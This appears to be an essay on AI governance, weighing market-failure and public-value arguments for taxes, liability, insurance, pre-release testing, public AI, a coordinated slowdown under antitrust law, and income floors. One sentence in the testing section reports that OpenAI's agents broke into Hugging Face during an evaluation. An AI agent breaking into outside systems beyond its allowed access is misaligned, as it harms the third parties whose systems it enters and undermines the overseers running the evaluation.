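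New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Chip Dispatch, 2026, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*). Anthropic took in $3 million about every 25 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The state is still building its capacity to enforce the law. In September, Governor Kathy Hochul announced the first full-time hire at the state's AI oversight office and said that New York could require an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire*). The attorney general created an enforcement unit in November (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

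### Taxes and the problem of optimism

A Pigouvian tax equals the harm an activity does to others, so a company that pays it should weigh that harm correctly. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, show why this may not work for AI. In their model, a developer can release a product to a limited number of users, learn something about its harms, and then release it widely or withdraw it. The developer may expect less harm than the regulator does.

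Suppose the tax is due after the damage occurs. A regulator who thinks the model adds 0.5 percentage points to the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe expects a bill of $50 billion. A developer who thinks it adds 0.1 points expects to pay only $10 billion, so it releases the model for a $20 billion gain. It would do this even if it could pay the full bill. If the law caps its liability, the incentive to hold the model back is weaker still.

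The regulator could instead charge developers in advance for the harm it expects. Guerreiro and colleagues find that the right tax must also correct for the developer's beliefs, including what it expects to learn from a trial. More optimistic developers owe more, so they have a reason to pretend to be worried, and the regulator can't tell which concerns are sincere.

A single tax rate per user can still produce the right final decision, because the regulator can effectively ban a harmful product by taxing away its entire price. But one rate generally cannot produce a trial of the right size, because optimistic and cautious developers respond to it differently. The errors could be large. Under one plausible assumption about how informative small trials are, the model's formula implies that a developer would run a trial four times as big as it should if its expected benefit from testing, relative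 to the cost of testing, were twice society's.

The model's solution is for the regulator to cap the number of trial users, then use the results to decide whether the product may be sold widely. The regulator does not need to know what the developer believes. A tax could achieve the same result, but it would have to confiscate the revenue of any developer that departed from the right number of users. The finding therefore counts only against simple taxes.

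The model also measures welfare using the regulator's beliefs, so it assumes the regulator's estimate is the one to follow. If the regulator were too pessimistic, its power to refuse approval would keep good products off the market.

In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) give two reasons to tax AI besides correcting behavior, which are to share its gains and to pay for oversight. If Anthropic's revenue continued at its third-quarter rate for a year, a 0.1 percent tax on it would raise $68 million, nearly seven times the budget of the federal testing center. Congress can also pass tax bills with a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while most other bills need 60 votes in the Senate.

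Faivre and Cen consider harms to rights, such as discrimination, poor candidates for taxation. An analyst of public values would agree, because a tax on discrimination would let a company pay to continue. People may also come to see a charge as permission. In 2000 the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported that more parents collected their children late after Israeli day-care centers began fining them for it. A tax on a data center's electricity raises no such problem, because using electricity does not violate anyone's rights. Virginia's legislators have approved such a tax, apparently the first in the country.

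### Liability and insurance

Liability works best when a court can trace the harm and the company can afford to pay for it. If an AI agent deletes a customer's files, its developer probably knows the cheapest way to prevent a repeat, and the prospect of damages gives the developer a reason to do so. Liability is less effective for catastrophes because an optimistic developer will underestimate the damages it might owe, the same problem that defeats a tax on realized damage, and because a company can't pay more than it is worth.

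Compulsory insurance would help with developers' optimism about risk, because premiums would depend on the insurer's estimate, not the developer's. But insurers have little experience to base prices on, and Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have tried to exclude AI liabilities from corporate policies. The world's reinsurers, which insure the insurers, had roughly $700 billion of capital in 2024, equal to 7 percent of a $10 trillion loss.

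The public value case for liability where victims are identifiable rests on more than compensation. A lawsuit like the one Adam Raine's parents brought against OpenAI can force a company to hand over records and explain itself in public. A settlement compensates the family but usually ends that process. Liability alone does not answer the objection to private control over public risk, because the company would still impose the risk and pay damages only afterward.

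### Testing before release

Mandatory outside testing, with power to block a release, has the broadest support. Guerreiro and colleagues favor it on economic grounds and compare it to the "sandboxes" where financial regulators let firms try new products on a few customers. Britain introduced these in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have used them since. The public value argument is that there is an imperfect monopoly over public risk, and giving a public body the power to block releases would help to end it.

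The two cases lead to different designs. An economist wants tests that provide information worth the delay, and might accept private auditors running the tests and making the final decision. An analyst of public values would let private auditors run the tests but would leave the final decision to a public authority. Amodei proposes a scheme modeled on aviation that could satisfy both. An outside tester, either an agency or a private evaluator that the government authorizes and inspects, would test models above a threshold of computing power, and the government could block a release.

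Testing before release is harder to justify for open-weight models. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a developer can withdraw a product after the trial, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. If release is irreversible, the best policy in their model is to permit it when the expected benefit to society exceeds the expected harm and forbid it otherwise, with no trial.

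Their model also leaves out harm that occurs before any trial. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation that OpenAI was running, and a rule about releases would not have stopped them. Regulators would need separate rules on how companies contain and use their models internally.

### Public AI and the shaping of markets

There is a market-failure case for public AI work that private firms will undersupply, such as safety research and tests that the whole industry can use. A publicly funded chatbot to compete with ChatGPT is harder to justify, because several firms already offer good ones cheaply. The exception comes from the race model, in which a cautious public project could make private competitors more careful. The public value case is strongest for independent testing, for which the United States partly lacks a provider. Bozeman's criteria give no reason to prefer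 a frontier model just because the state owns it.

Mariana Mazzucato, an economist at University College London, thinks that governments should do more than repair markets. In *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013) she argued that public agencies had created and shaped industries by funding risky early work, including the research behind the internet and satellite navigation. She objects that the public then carries much of the risk and receives little of the reward. For example, the US government lent $535 million to the solar company Solyndra and $465 million to Tesla. Taxpayers bore the loss when Solyndra went bankrupt, but Tesla only repaid its loan with interest, even though it later became very valuable.

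Her remedy is to attach conditions to public support, such as affordable prices, reinvestment of profits or a public stake in the company. Governments could attach similar conditions to the research money, government contracts and power grid connections that AI companies need from them. A public hospital system that bought medical AI could require that it work in patients' languages and be open to outside testing. Such conditions let governments secure a public value without owning the technology or waiting for a failure, an option missing from Bozeman's list.

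The value of these conditions depends on the government that sets them. The Defense Department, for example, used its buying power against Anthropic after the company refused to allow some uses on safety grounds. Deirdre McCloskey and Alberto Mingardi also argue in *The Myth of the Entrepreneurial State* (2020) that Mazzucato credits governments with successes that were mostly unplanned, and that officials cannot know which direction an industry should take. Their criticism applies most to picking winners. It applies less to conditions like testing and language coverage, because companies can still compete over how to meet them.

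### A coordinated slowdown and the antitrust suit

In the race model, companies can all be better off if each credibly commits to slow down. An antitrust lawyer sees such commitments as competitors agreeing to supply less. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements under the rule of reason, but they condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements to limit output.

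Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, applies this law to a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed. Under the scheme, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the other developers, which pause work on similar models until the danger is under control. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is little legal risk. If the companies sign a binding agreement, a court might find it illegal outright. The scheme is easier to defend if each company contracts separately with a shared auditor, though one company's failed test would still restrict another's output.

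The features that make a pause work, such as commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, are also evidence that an agreement exists. Companies may also be unable to defend the pause on safety grounds. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

On September 18, 2026, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California on behalf of a proposed national class of paying users. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development and that this reduces the value of their subscriptions. They say the agreement largely formed on September 12, when Amodei published an essay urging a coordinated slowdown and the leaders of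 the other three companies publicly agreed.

Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for rules. A court may doubt that four public statements amount to an agreement. Amodei's essay asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, but Altman replied that the companies don't need to wait for one.

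Few people outside the companies want to give them a broad antitrust exemption. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered the question opposed one, though many would welcome guidance, such as letters in which the Justice Department states whether it would challenge a particular plan. One expert warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*), and the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Some senators had tried to add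 an exemption to the annual defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

A private agreement to slow AI development also raises a public value objection, because the companies would decide how much risk everyone faces and how long everyone waits for new medicines. Antitrust relief would make the agreement legal, but the companies would still be making those decisions for the public.

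A statute could solve both problems. Felstead points out that if Congress required developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, obeying the law would plainly not be a conspiracy. The decision would also rest with elected officials. But an American statute would not bind developers in China, and a slowdown that only some countries observed might just change who leads the race. Felstead sees no sign that such a law is imminent.

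### Income floors

An income floor guarantees that nobody's income falls below a set level. Standard cost-benefit analysis is a poor guide to it, because the analysis counts a dollar the same whoever receives it. If the government moves $1,000 from a surgeon to a laid-off cashier, the gain and the loss cancel out, and the cost of administering the transfer makes the net benefit negative.

Lienke (2023), in *Justifying Redistributive Regulations*, describes the usual argument that regulators should enlarge the economy and leave Congress to share it out through taxes and transfers. Lienke objects that this makes no sense for regulations that implement the transfer programs themselves. Speck (2026), in *Leiserson & Bryant*, reports that Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center would exempt such rules from the White House's cost-benefit requirements. Economists do have a market-failure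 argument for unemployment insurance, because private insurers would attract mainly people who expected to lose their jobs.

The subsistence criterion directly supports an income floor but doesn't determine how high it should be. Labor data do not yet show mass displacement. Amodei suggests starting with measures such as wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when people have to take worse-paid jobs, and turning to long-term income support if the losses prove permanent. American law already extends unemployment benefits automatically when a state's unemployment rate rises far enough. Strengthening these extensions would cost little unless AI caused large job losses.

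### Support, opposition and silence

| Intervention | Market-failure verdict | Public value verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure laws | Support, if regulators or courts can use the information | Support, especially for information that citizens can see |
| Taxes | Support for harms that officials can measure; weak for uncertain catastrophes | Support as funding for oversight; opposition to selling permission for discrimination or catastrophic risk |
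| Liability and insurance | Support, up to what companies and insurers can pay | Support for identifiable victims; opposition as the only limit on public risk |
| Outside testing with power to block release | Support where the possible harm is large and uncertain | Support, if a public authority has the last word |
| Public AI | Support for shared tests and research; doubtful for ordinary chatbots | Support where providers are scarce; silence on who should own frontier models |
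| Slowdown by private agreement | Divided between the race externality and market power | Opposition, because companies would set the public's risk |
| Slowdown required by law | Support if the benefits exceed the cost of delay | Support if elected bodies decide; silence on its length |
| Income floors | Mostly silence | Support |

### The reasons that current law gives

Under Article 1, the European Union's AI Act is meant to improve the internal market and encourage trustworthy AI, while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. The market aim is mainly to prevent 27 countries from adopting conflicting rules, which is different from correcting an externality.

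The act also contains inalienability rules, which a company cannot avoid by paying its users or getting their consent. For example, it bans social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, and systems that cause significant harm by exploiting people's age or disability. Guerreiro and colleagues see the EU's testing and prohibitions as close to the policy their model recommends, and contrast them with America's greater reliance on lawsuits after harm occurs. This describes the economic effect fairly, but European legislators justified the prohibitions by appealing to rights.

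The California and New York laws rest mainly on public safety and information, and neither legislature had to identify a market failure before acting. In its findings for SB 53, California's legislature cited catastrophic risk, transparency and public trust. It also set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing facility for research. This provision is closer to the public value argument for supplying a missing resource. New York defines catastrophic risk by its consequences, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of property damage.

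Federal agencies have to justify their rules, and Circular A-4, the White House guide to regulatory analysis, tells them how to do so and how to estimate costs and benefits. The government issued the circular in 2003, replaced it in 2023 and returned to the 2003 version in January 2025 (Cordes, 2026, *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*).

The restored version leaves more room for public values than one might expect. To justify a rule, an agency may cite a significant market failure or "some other compelling public need", such as fairness or privacy. A 2003 commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticized the draft for this because earlier guidelines had required agencies to explain which market failure they meant to correct. A Transportation Department guide, *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, also cites a 2011 executive order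 that lets agencies consider values such as equity and human dignity, where the law permits.

A federal agency could therefore cite public value as a reason to regulate frontier AI, though it would still have to estimate costs and benefits. The circular does not bind Congress or the states, and no federal agency yet has general authority to license frontier models.

### Government failure and the "nirvana" fallacy

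In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz criticized the "nirvana" approach, in which analysts compare a real market with an ideal one and conclude that the government should step in. Bozeman's framework can lead analysts to the same mistake, because showing that neither companies nor officials provide a public value does not show that officials could provide it if they tried.

American drug regulation shows that a power to block products can prevent harm but may also slow innovation. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve thalidomide without better evidence of safety. The drug caused birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide, but very few of them were American. In 1962 Congress responded by requiring companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new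 drugs introduced each year had fallen by more than half since the law, and he attributed most of the decline to it. Others have pointed out that the decline began before the law and that other countries had one too.

The lesson for AI is to limit what a regulator may block. A power to block models only over a few catastrophic risks would probably do less unseen harm than a general requirement to prove that a model is useful. Officials could also misuse this power. The Trump administration temporarily suspended two Anthropic models with few rules and little transparency, which illustrates the risk. Letting courts review each refusal, publishing the reasons and setting a deadline for decisions would reduce that risk.

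Regulation also has to be compared with what happens without it. At present, companies whose own staff doubt that their strongest models are safe to release assess those models themselves, while competing with close rivals. Demsetz's argument gives no reason to assume that this arrangement is better than an imperfect regulator.

### Weighing values without a formula

Bozeman provides no rule for choosing between public values that conflict. If blocking a model would protect people from a cyberattack but delay a cancer treatment, his criteria provide reasons for and against blocking it but no way to weigh them. An economist can at least compare the two effects by converting both into dollars.

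The economist's total also depends on judgments. Counting every dollar equally gives rich people more influence, because they can pay more for what they want. The 2023 version of Circular A-4 encouraged agencies to consider giving extra weight to benefits for poorer people. Cordes, who reviewed the draft, objected that such weights are subjective. He wanted agencies to report efficiency and distribution separately and leave the weighing to decision-makers and the political process. Bozeman expects public values to be weighed in much the same way.

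A break-even calculation can make the choice clearer without putting a price on the value. Circular A-4 recommends one when an agency can't quantify an important benefit. In the $60 billion example, blocking the release would cost society $10 billion, or about $30 for each American. People would still disagree about whether keeping decisions about such risks in public hands is worth that much, but a legislature could decide knowing the cost.

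The objection still limits the framework. Public value analysis can show that a decision belongs to a legislature and which considerations the legislature should not ignore, but it cannot determine how long a slowdown should last.

### Counting the same harm twice

The same evidence can also seem to support several conclusions. The race between developers bears on externalities, imperfect monopoly, short time horizons and the protection of human survival, so an analyst who added these together would count one danger four times. An agency would also be double-counting if it included a million possible deaths in its cost estimate and then treated the threat to human life as a further reason to act.

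One way to avoid this is to ask whether the public value objection would remain if the companies paid the full expected cost of the harm. Little of the objection to a data center's electricity use would remain. People would still have no say in the risk from the $60 billion release, and payment would not make it acceptable for a chatbot to manipulate a child in crisis. Only the objection that remains after payment is a separate argument, and the size of the harm should not count toward its strength.

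Economists can reply that people's dislike of unfairness is an external cost. Calabresi and Melamed made a similar argument about kidney sales, which distress some people. If analysts could measure that distress, they could add it to the other costs and would not need a second framework. But the measured distress would depend on how much the distressed people were willing to pay to avoid it. The case for banning kidney sales would then weaken whenever the ban's supporters became poorer, though most of them don't think their reason for supporting it depends on their wealth.
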